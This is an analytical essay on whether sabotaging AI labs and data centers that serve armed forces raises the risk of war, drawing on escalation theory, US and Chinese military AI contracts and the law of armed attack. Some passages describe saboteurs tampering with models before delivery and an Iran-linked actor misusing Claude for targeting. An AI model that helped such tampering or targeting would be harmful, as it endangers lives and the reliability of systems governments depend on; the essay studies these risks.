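# Escalation risk in sabotaging AI infrastructure tied to a state's military

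## How a target's military role can raise the risk of escalation

Sabotage of AI infrastructure is deliberate damage to the laboratories and data centers that build and run AI systems, or to their equipment, software or data. The saboteur may use a software intrusion, an insider or a missile. Some of the companies that own these facilities also work for armed forces, so if a rival state sabotages them, the targeted state may treat the act as an attack on its national defense and respond with force. Strategists have written about escalation since the early Cold War, but they wrote mostly about nuclear weapons, and their ideas need some adjustment before they apply to privately owned AI facilities.

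A single data center might train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time), run a public chatbot and answer queries for a defense ministry. If a cyberattack disabled the cooling and the operators switched the machines off before they overheated, all three services would stop. The government could see the attack as a crime against a company, a blow to a national technology project, or the opening move of a war. The attacker may have cared only about the training run. But the damage would be the same in each case, so the government could not decide which interpretation to act on from an engineer's report on the cooling plant.

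### Kahn's ladder

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as significant. A state can therefore escalate without noticing if only its opponent sees the change as significant. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defense target in western Bosnia because the weapon suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

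Escalation is usually pictured as a ladder. In the best-known version, from *On Escalation*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn ranked hostile acts from mild to catastrophic, with a decision before each step. The ladder has forty-four rungs and six thresholds, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top is "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. A threshold is a point at which the parties believe the kind of conflict has changed, such as the first open use of force.

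Kahn was more pessimistic in 1960, when he wrote as though escalation would probably run out of control. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on. Even so, Kahn offered his escalation ladder as an aid to understanding and, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), warned against using it as a rigid template for every crisis.

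The cooling attack supports the warning, because it has no single place on the ladder. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces the rungs with Kahn's notes. The attack belongs on rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", if judged by its method. That rung includes illegal acts through clandestine or unattributed channels and is well below any use of nuclear weapons. The attack's location crosses one of Kahn's more important thresholds, the one between the enemy's homeland and everywhere else. Its function resembles either rung 27, a careful attack on part of the other side's weapons systems, or rung 28, an attack on expensive installations such as bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants (which enriched uranium). A cooling failure is less grave than Kahn's upper rungs, which presuppose a nuclear crisis. But the attack's place on the ladder depends on whether it is judged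 by method, location or function, and the victim chooses which to use.

Kahn ranked the attack on weapons (rung 27) as milder than the attack on rung 28, which suggests that a target's military role does not always raise the risk of escalation. During a war, striking the other side's forces while sparing its dams is a form of restraint. In peacetime, the victim of an attack on military capability has to ask whether a war is starting. A target's military role therefore probably adds little risk in the middle of a war, and may even reduce it, but adds more in a tense peace. The same difficulty faces Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which has its own escalation ladder.

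### Schelling's limits

The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how adversaries stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he argued that the limits in a limited war need "at least some kind of mutual recognition and acquiescence". Enemies often have to reach this without talking, since they may be unable to negotiate or unwilling to trust what they hear. They can do it by settling on what he called a focal point, something that both can see and that each expects the other to see.

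Schelling tried the idea on small and, by his own account, unscientific samples. In one puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much of the territory on a map as possible without an armed clash, and each had to choose a line without contacting the other. Of the 43 respondents, 28 drew the line exactly along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river stood out because the map showed only one, while there were too many roads for any single road to do so. Schelling thought the same logic applied to retreats. Someone who has demanded 60 percent and falls back to 50 can hold that position, whereas someone who falls back to 49 looks as if he will keep retreating.

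Thomas Schelling's large historical example is the Korean War. According to a passage from his later book *Arms and Influence* that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The other side did not attack the bases in Japan, the vital area of Pusan or, except with shore batteries, American ships at sea. Within those limits, the armies fought as hard as they could.

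Attacking only commercial targets could serve as a clear limit on the sabotage of AI facilities. A commercial target is a facility with no known work for armed forces beyond ordinary sales, and a rule that spares everything else is simple enough for both sides to recognize. The rule doesn't work for the data center in the example, because the same building does both commercial and military work. Saboteurs could still observe other limits, such as causing no deaths, causing no physical destruction, or attacking only one site. A limit of three weeks' delay would be useless, because no obvious difference separates three weeks from four.

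Both theorists have critics. Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the Cold War literature on escalation, exemplified by Kahn, deeply flawed because it relied so heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. *Contra Schelling* finds lasting value in Schelling's work on limiting nuclear escalation, but argues that his assumptions about coercion by a dominant power were doubtful even in the Cold War and are less suited to a world of many interconnected actors. The second criticism matters for data centers because their owners, foreign customers and, in some cases, allied governments that use them may not recognize a limit that two rivals do.

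### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, hoping to gain from it. Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it used unrestricted submarine warfare to try to cripple the British war economy. The campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something it does not expect the other to see as escalatory. In 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea. American leaders had dismissed the possibility that China might intervene, and Beijing's attempts to warn them had been too subtle. China sent in its army, and two more years of attrition followed. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which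 contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

The cooling attack could be any of these. The attacker may have wanted to blind the ministry, or it may have wanted to slow the training run without knowing that the ministry was a customer. Its software may also have spread to a site it had not targeted. The difference matters for prevention because a threat of retaliation works only on a government that knows it is about to cross a line. A government that does not know must first learn that the site has a military use, and a state that hides its military work there withholds that information.

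*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorization. Kahn likewise thought annihilation by accident unlikely, though he believed nations might choose to escalate all the way to it. This is a fair corrective to talk of states stumbling into war, but inadvertent escalation can still lead to a deliberate decision to fight, as it did when China entered the Korean War. The advance toward the Chinese border was inadvertent escalation, and Chinese leaders responded deliberately. Sabotage of a data center with a hidden or half-known military role could easily follow the same pattern, with the attacker misjudging the situation and the victim then deliberately choosing its response.

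### Three routes from military role to escalation

A military role could push that choice toward force in at least three ways.

The first route to escalation is the loss of a capability the victim needs. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO's conventional operations against Soviet radars and missile submarines could make Moscow fear that it would soon be helpless against a nuclear first strike, and so tempt it to use nuclear weapons early. The risk came from the targets' function, whatever NATO intended. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that nuclear powers may likewise feel pressure to strike first if they come to doubt that their retaliatory forces would survive. The article covers AI inside nuclear systems, not sabotaged laboratories. It also says that armed forces want systems that work and hesitate to hand critical tasks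 to software they cannot fully validate. If so, a state could probably survive a week without anything a commercial data center holds. The risk of escalation by this route depends on how much the military relies on the site and whether it has a substitute.

A victim may also infer that war is coming. The National Academies' *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* describes a case in which one invented country, Zendia, is preparing a physical attack on another, Ruritania. Ruritania launches a cyberattack first to delay and disrupt the preparations. A defense ministry that loses its AI service during a standoff has to consider that it may be the target of a similar attack. Even if a spare system is running within the hour and nothing of value is lost, the ministry may still wonder why a rival wanted the service down that night.

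Finally, sabotage of a military target can trigger a commitment that the victim has made. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes threats that are persuasive in themselves from threats that a government has to make persuasive. Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches was of the first kind, while going to war over Poland was a decision Britain had to weigh. An attacker can set off commitments of the second kind without wanting to. Germany's 1914 plan for invading France sent troops through Belgium, which activated Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium, even though keeping Britain out was a central aim of German diplomacy. Similarly, a government that has publicly promised to treat attacks on its defense systems as attacks on the country must respond to the sabotage of a data center whose loss it might privately have accepted, or look as if it had bluffed. Much depends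 on whether the sabotage counts as an armed attack, the grade of force that gives a state the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

Different measures weaken different routes. A backup system weakens the first but does little about the second. Keeping the ministry's contract secret weakens the third, because the public won't expect the government to honor a promise about a site they have never heard of, but it makes inadvertent escalation more likely. Moving the military work to a separate building would help with all of them, at least against an attacker who knew of the move and cared about it. The sharing of people, equipment or facilities by functions that a state would defend very differently is called entanglement.

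### What a limited attack needs in order to stay limited

Supporters of limited sabotage can reply that calibrated signaling lets an attacker make its intentions clear to the victim. This means choosing the size, target, timing and publicity of an act to show resolve and a wish to stop there. An attacker might disable one cooling system, leave the others running, and count on the rival to infer that worse damage is possible but avoidable.

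That inference has four requirements. The victim must know who sent the signal. The limit must be easy to recognize, as the river was. The victim must also interpret the limit as the attacker does, since an attack that stays within a plainly visible limit can still look like the first of several. Finally, there must be a point at which the victim can stop without appearing to capitulate and the attacker can stop without appearing to have failed.

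Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965, easily met the first requirement. Planners chose targets closer and closer to Hanoi and increased the number of sorties so that the leaders there would expect worse bombing and abandon the insurgency in the South. The threat was less clear than Washington intended, and even a clear threat would probably have failed because Hanoi was so committed and the United States was willing to inflict only limited destruction.

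The National Academies argue, in a chapter meant more to raise issues than to settle them, that cyberattacks make signaling harder. A signal has to stand out from the constant intrusions by criminals and teenagers that governments face. Openly claiming an attack is of limited help when the two sides distrust each other. Patriotic hackers may join in on their own, and the targeted government is likely to mistake their attacks for official policy. The victim may also need a long time to assess the damage while its leaders feel pressure to act at once, which encourages them to assume the worst. The chapter raises the question of how a cyberconflict ends but does not answer it.

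An attack that nobody claims fails the first requirement, but it may be easier for the victim to tolerate, because a government that cannot name the attacker, or prefers not to, faces less public expectation to respond. If that government stayed silent for this reason, its silence would not be a result of the attacker's careful choice of limit. Schelling also noted that one side may see an advantage in refusing to agree on limits, to keep the other afraid of war. A victim with that motive could understand the signal perfectly and still decline to acknowledge it.

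### Four questions for the historical cases

Theory alone cannot say which of these effects is strongest. Past attacks on companies, networks and nuclear plants give some evidence, provided that the same questions go to each:

1. What did the target do for the armed forces, and who knew it?
2. What did the victim call the attack?
3. What did the victim do in return?
4. Did the exchange then climb or stop?

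The effect of a target's military role on escalation depends heavily on who knew about it. If the attacker did not know, any escalation was inadvertent in at least that respect. If the victim's public did not know, escalation probably could not have happened through the commitment route.

How a government responds to an attack is better evidence of escalation than what it calls the attack. Calling it a "crime" suggests a different response from calling it an "act of war", but officials may well choose the label after deciding how to respond. Visible actions can also mislead, because a covert response can stay secret for years and make the victim look more restrained than it was. If an exchange stops, the two sides may have recognized a limit, the victim may have lacked the means to continue, or a settlement on another matter may have ended it.

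The cases are meant to compare commercial targets with military-linked ones (facilities that do work for armed forces, whether or not they also serve civilians), but they rarely differ only in the target's military role. For example, a military-linked site hit by missiles in wartime and a company that loses its files to hackers in peacetime also differ in the weapon used and the state of relations between the countries. Any of these differences could account for a difference in the response.

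## What AI laboratories do for the armed forces of the United States and China

Information about AI laboratories' work for the armed forces is fairly easy to find for American laboratories and much harder to find for Chinese ones. The Pentagon issues press releases about its AI suppliers, and a lawsuit by one of them has made more details public. Chinese military units publish some of their purchasing notices, but these rarely show what happened after the purchase.

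### American contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's office for data and AI, the CDAO, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of frontier models: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and xAI (Grok) (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, for uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to office work.

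Some laboratories were already doing secret work for the government. Anthropic had supplied the government since 2024 and was the first advanced AI company to put its tools into agencies that do classified work, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

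The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 networks handle information classified up to "secret", the middle of three main American classification levels according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon described the intended uses only in general terms, such as helping troops make decisions in complex operations.

Many employees use commercial models for more ordinary work on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. If that experience is typical, the armed forces could lose GenAI.mil for a while without much harm to their ability to fight.

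### Claude in the war against Iran

The intelligence work matters more. Palantir, a defense technology company, runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and have passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. During the preparations, Maven and Claude reportedly proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) attributes this account to the Washington Post, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the process. Palantir's system also recommends weapons for each target, according to a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for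 AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Those totals don't show how many of the targets Claude proposed or how many of its proposals officers rejected, and the evidence on how much it contributed is weak. The evidence that it helped with targeting is good, even though most of the sources are anonymous, because the BBC's own interviews support that claim.

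Anthropic itself may not know what role Claude played in a strike on an Iranian school. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). American forces may have used other models too. A senior Pentagon official claimed that they had used Grok in strikes on Iran, according to *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (Cumhuriyet, 2026).

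### The dispute over Claude

By the time the war began, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. He gave his department six months to remove the company's models.

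Courts have disagreed over whether the Pentagon may label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but not out of the whole federal government.

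The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

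The dispute is also an unusual test of how easily an army can replace a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the full transition was complete. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in operations against Iran less than two weeks before the October announcement. A week after the announcement, Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had not affected operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the BBC that the delay showed such models were not "plug and play".

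The change took at least about seven months, counting from Hegseth's order to the Pentagon's announcement. The old model kept working in the meantime, whereas sabotage would come without notice. But the next replacement should be quicker, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers and has already put models from OpenAI and xAI into Maven.

### Data centers on military land

An executive order of July 2025 required the Pentagon to look for sites on its bases that it could lease for data centers. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centers on more than 3,000 acres at five bases, most of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The companies would lease the land and pay for, build and run the facilities.

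These plans don't establish that anyone is training a frontier model on a base. A rival might easily confuse where a data center is with whom it serves. One on Air Force land could serve only commercial customers, while one in an ordinary business park could run a model for military intelligence. Even so, a missile strike on the data center on Air Force land would hit an American military base, and the government would find it hard to treat that as an attack on a private company.

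### Chinese laboratories

China's armed forces buy AI from companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The prominent winners included state-owned defense firms and research institutes, but also many newer private companies. Most of these suppliers are not frontier laboratories, and a contract for image recognition does not show who trains China's largest models.

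The evidence on commercial language models is thinner. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a model from the American company Meta into a military tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's license forbade military use. In June 2025, an unnamed American official accused DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, of willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, but Reuters could not verify the claim. That October, Reuters described about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

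Tenders that name DeepSeek are also poor evidence that the company works for the Chinese army, though they are good evidence that Chinese units wanted to use its models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run), so an army unit can download a model without the company's help. Meta's model, for example, reached the Chinese military without Meta's consent.

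Commercial services can also have hostile military users. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes a report in which Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. That use did not make Anthropic an Iranian military supplier. If "military-linked" included every laboratory with military users, it would cover almost every large laboratory.

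### Five degrees of military work

A useful way to sort the ties between AI laboratories and the armed forces is by what the armed forces would lose if a laboratory or data center stopped working. What a rival could see of those ties is a separate question.

| Tie | Example | What a rival could see | What it probably could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales and downloads | A Chinese unit downloads a DeepSeek model | Some tenders and research papers | Whether anyone uses the model |
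| Office work | GenAI.mil | Announcements and user numbers | Which tasks depend on it |
| Intelligence and targeting | Commercial models in Maven | The names of the suppliers, and press reports | Which building runs the model, and how much analysts rely on it |
| Command systems | AI in the American joint command network | Strategy documents | The connections between systems |
| Location on a base | Data centers on Air Force land | Lease notices, construction and fences | The customers |

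The American list of suppliers is easy to get. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from a research center at Fudan University, repeated all eight names less than six weeks after the Pentagon published them. An attacker could hardly claim not to know that OpenAI or Google worked for the Pentagon. It could more plausibly claim not to know that a particular building was used for that work, since each company rents or owns many buildings and the agreements do not identify them.

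Of the five ties, the one to command systems is the gravest and the least documented for frontier laboratories. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American program, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI is central to the part of the program that interprets incoming data, and one of the program's lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. However, the developers they list are contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton. Fujimoto and Benz think frontier models will probably end up in military tools through partnerships with such contractors. This forecast is reasonable, but it does not show that a frontier laboratory now supports nuclear command.

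### Acton on entanglement

The argument that entanglement can cause a war comes from work on nuclear command. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made it in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), using the American system for detecting missile launches as his main example.

The United States uses its early-warning satellites and radars to detect a nuclear attack and, in conventional war, to help missile defenses find and intercept missiles with ordinary warheads. China or Russia would therefore have a strong reason to attack them in a conventional war, so that more of its own conventional missiles got through. But the attack would also damage America's ability to see a nuclear strike coming, even if the attacker cared only about the conventional battle.

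Acton described three ways in which this could lead to nuclear escalation:

1. The first is misinterpreted warning. American leaders see an attack on the satellites and wrongly conclude that the enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons.
2. He called the second the damage-limitation window. American leaders may not expect a nuclear strike at once, but they fear that further losses will leave them unable to limit the damage if one comes. They might therefore act before the window closes.
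3. The third is crisis instability, the older fear that a state will lose its nuclear forces, or the means to command them, unless it uses them first.

None of the three routes to escalation requires an attacker that wants a nuclear war. Acton added a problem specific to computer networks, which is that a victim that finds an intruder in its early-warning system may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy on the system or to destroy it.

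### What carries over to AI

Misinterpreted warning is the risk that carries over best to AI infrastructure. In the cooling attack on a shared data center, for example, the ministry could mistake an attempt to slow a training run for the start of a war. Acton's point about spying also applies, perhaps more strongly. Rivals have an obvious motive to steal a laboratory's weights, so a laboratory is likely to find intruders who came only to copy them. If the laboratory also works for the armed forces, the government might mistake the theft for preparation for an attack.

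The damage-limitation window and crisis instability are much weaker for AI because both depend on the loss of something scarce that the victim needs to survive a nuclear war. Early-warning satellites are few, expensive and slow to replace. A model is a set of files, and the Pentagon can run a copy far from the laboratory that trained it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once the government had deployed them in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. This suggests the deployed copies could keep working if someone disabled the laboratory. The government would lose later versions and perhaps technical support, which matters over months rather than hours.

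Copies of a model still need computers to run on. The Pentagon can't move secret work to just any available commercial server, so an attack on the computers behind a classified network could do more immediate military harm than an attack on a famous laboratory. A rival that wanted to slow AI without affecting the armed forces would do better to attack a training site than a site that serves military users, if it could tell the two apart.

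Inadvertent escalation is more likely with data centers than with early-warning satellites because an attacker may not know what a given data center does. American and Russian planners have long known what the satellites do, but an attacker may not know which models run in a data center, and the workloads may move from one month to the next.

### When a model may be compromised

Copying a model protects it well against destruction but poorly against tampering, because if a saboteur altered the model before the laboratory delivered it, every copy would carry the change. The government would then have to question every system that used the model, including those that seemed to work perfectly.

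CSET argues in a policy brief on AI in military decisions that leaders could escalate deliberately if they learn that someone has compromised an AI system. They become unsure whether critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack. If conflict already appears imminent, they may choose to act while they still trust what they have. The brief also describes two other routes, in which interference with an AI system sets off failures that nobody intended, or bad information from an AI system leads to inadvertent escalation.

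CSET's hypothetical scenario depends heavily on conflict appearing imminent. In a calm year, a defense ministry that found a tampered model could remove it and investigate, but during a standoff it might have only days. The long effort to replace Claude suggests that days would not be enough if the armed forces relied heavily on one model. CSET recommends restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant.

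The American dispute shows that officials take possible tampering seriously. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions, but Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. If the government worries about tampering by an American company in open litigation, it would presumably worry more about a hostile intelligence service that had spent a month in the company's systems.

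### Telling military AI from civilian AI

A rival that wanted to avoid sabotaging military AI would first have to identify it. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is very hard. They contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do the same thing. For example, a model that summarizes insurance claims can also summarize intelligence reports, with no visible change to the building where it runs.

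An inspection thorough enough to verify that a data center did no military work would expose both military and commercial secrets, so states would be reluctant to agree to one. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI therefore falls into a "dead zone" for arms control.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast data centers with the missiles inspected under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show from outside whether a data center is used for military work.

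Vaynman and Volpe propose designing military AI so that it can be distinguished from civilian AI. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would enforce common standards such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products or shut non-members out of their markets.

Their proposal is mainly about arms control, but it would also affect sabotage. Separate military hardware would let a cautious attacker limit its attack to commercial sites, much as the river on Schelling's map gave his two commanders a boundary, but it would also show a less cautious attacker where the military systems were. A government might accept that trade-off if it feared mistakes more than deliberate attacks, but it would have little reason to do so in the middle of a war.

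### How an attack changes the estimated chance of war

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the misinterpretation problem more precise. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival is about to start a war and a 98 percent chance that the rival only wants to slow the government's AI program. A rival planning a war would have a 50 percent chance of attacking the military-linked laboratory, because it would want to weaken the armed forces first. A rival that only wanted to slow AI would have a 5 percent chance of attacking that laboratory, because it could choose other targets.

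Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 20 of them the rival is planning a war, and in 10 of those it attacks the laboratory. In the other 980 it only wants to slow AI, and it attacks the laboratory in 49. That makes 59 attacks, of which 10 come before a war:

P(war | attack) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The attack has raised the government's estimate from 2 percent to about 17 percent. If both kinds of rival would attack a purely commercial laboratory with probability 0.05, an attack there would leave the estimate at 2 percent, because it would give no information about which kind of rival the government faces. The change in the estimate depends on the ratio between the two kinds of rival's probabilities of attack, which is 10 for the military-linked laboratory and 1 for the commercial one.

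| Change to the example | Chance of war before | War-planner attacks | AI-slower attacks | Chance of war after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: military-linked laboratory | 2% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 17% |
| None: commercial laboratory | 2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| The AI-slower has few other targets | 2% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| The AI-slower carefully avoids military work | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 51% |
| A crisis is already under way | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
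| Relations are very calm | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| The war-planner also wants to hit commercial laboratories | 2% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 9% |

The third row may be the most realistic for the United States. Most of its leading laboratories now have military agreements, so a rival that wanted to slow American AI would find it hard to avoid attacking a laboratory that has one. Such an attack would then be weak evidence of a coming war. In the fourth row, the more carefully states that only want to slow AI avoid military-linked laboratories, the more alarming an attack on one becomes.

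This inference could also apply to the commercial laboratory. Days before he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology. A war planner who expected a government to requisition commercial models might attack their makers beforehand, as in the last row.

The example makes two simplifications that affect the result in opposite directions. It leaves out rivals that want neither war nor sabotage. If half of the 980 peaceful rivals would never attack anything, the other half would carry out only about 25 attacks, and the chance of war after an attack on the military-linked laboratory would rise to about 29 percent. The example also assumes that the government knows who attacked. If the government sees only a 50 percent chance that the rival was responsible, and would still put the chance of war at 2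 percent after an attack by someone else, its estimate would fall to about 9 percent.

A government that faced a 17 percent chance of war might well put its forces on alert, even though the peaceful explanation would be almost five times as likely. Its rival would then have to decide what the alert meant.

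## What states and the law say would count as an armed attack

A government that has put its forces on alert after an act of sabotage still has to decide whether it may use them. Public debate often confuses two legal questions at this point. The self-defense question is whether the attack gives the victim a right to use force. The targeting question is whether an army may lawfully hit a particular object once a war is under way. The answers can differ for the same building. A laboratory that writes targeting software may be a lawful target in wartime, but its government may have no right to go to war over a peacetime attack on it.

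### The right to use force in self-defense

The law of self-defense starts with two articles of the UN Charter, which O'Meara (2025) restates in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Because the two articles use different terms, most lawyers conclude that some uses of force are too minor to be armed attacks.

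In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and it measured gravity by "scale and effects". The United States had backed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined Nicaraguan harbors. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The court held that supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack, but that sending armed bands over a border could be one if the same operation by a regular army would have been.

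A state that suffers a use of force short of an armed attack can go to the Security Council, impose sanctions, or take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the other state but are lawful as a response to its wrongdoing. On the usual view, countermeasures cannot include force. However, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*, part of an online reference work for lawyers, the United States has consistently argued that any illegal use of force entitles the victim to respond with force. On that view, it could use force in response to an attack on an American laboratory that most other governments would consider too minor to justify force.

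The victim state does not have to show that the target belonged to its armed forces. A missile that destroyed a commercial data center in Virginia would be an attack on American territory, and it could be an armed attack even if the data center stored only civilian data.

A target's location matters more than its ownership. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered American strikes on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in the late 1980s. Washington had justified the strikes partly by citing a mine explosion that damaged a tanker, the Texaco Caribbean. The judges held that the explosion was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship, because it did not fly the American flag. By analogy, a strike on an American company's data center abroad is first of all an attack on the country where it stands, as with the Amazon data centers that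 Iran hit in the Gulf in 2026. The judges also left open whether the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense. A target's military status may therefore reduce the scale of damage that the law requires, but this may not apply to a contractor's office, which is not part of the armed forces as a warship is.

### Cyber operations

No treaty explains how to apply "scale and effects" to software, though the Tallinn Manual is the best-known attempt. Jensen's 2018 article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* traces the project to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007, after which a cyber defense center in Tallinn assembled a group of legal experts. The first edition dealt with armed conflict, and the second covered a much wider range of cyber operations. The editions record the experts' views, and neither binds any government or represents NATO policy.

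The experts compared cyber operations with physical attacks. If an intruder's software opened a dam and the flood killed people downstream, the operation would be treated like a missile strike with the same effects. The Cyber Law Toolkit similarly limits the category of undoubted armed attacks to cyber operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people or significantly damage property.

Below that level, opinions differ. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether a cyber operation that crashed a major stock exchange would be an armed attack. Some thought financial loss could never be enough, while others thought it depended on how catastrophic the consequences were. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could make a cyberattack an armed attack. Australia considers whether the damage is equivalent to that of a traditional armed attack, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit.

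A military contract can indirectly affect whether sabotage counts as an armed attack. The Tallinn experts listed eight factors that governments would probably consider when deciding whether a cyber operation was a use of force, including its military character. Severity mattered most, however, and a close link to military operations could at most make a borderline case look graver.

The contract also changes the foreseeable effects of sabotage, because a failure in an army's software, unlike one in an insurer's, could lead to deaths in battle. If soldiers died because the sabotage left them unable to see an approaching assault, the victim state could count their deaths among its effects.

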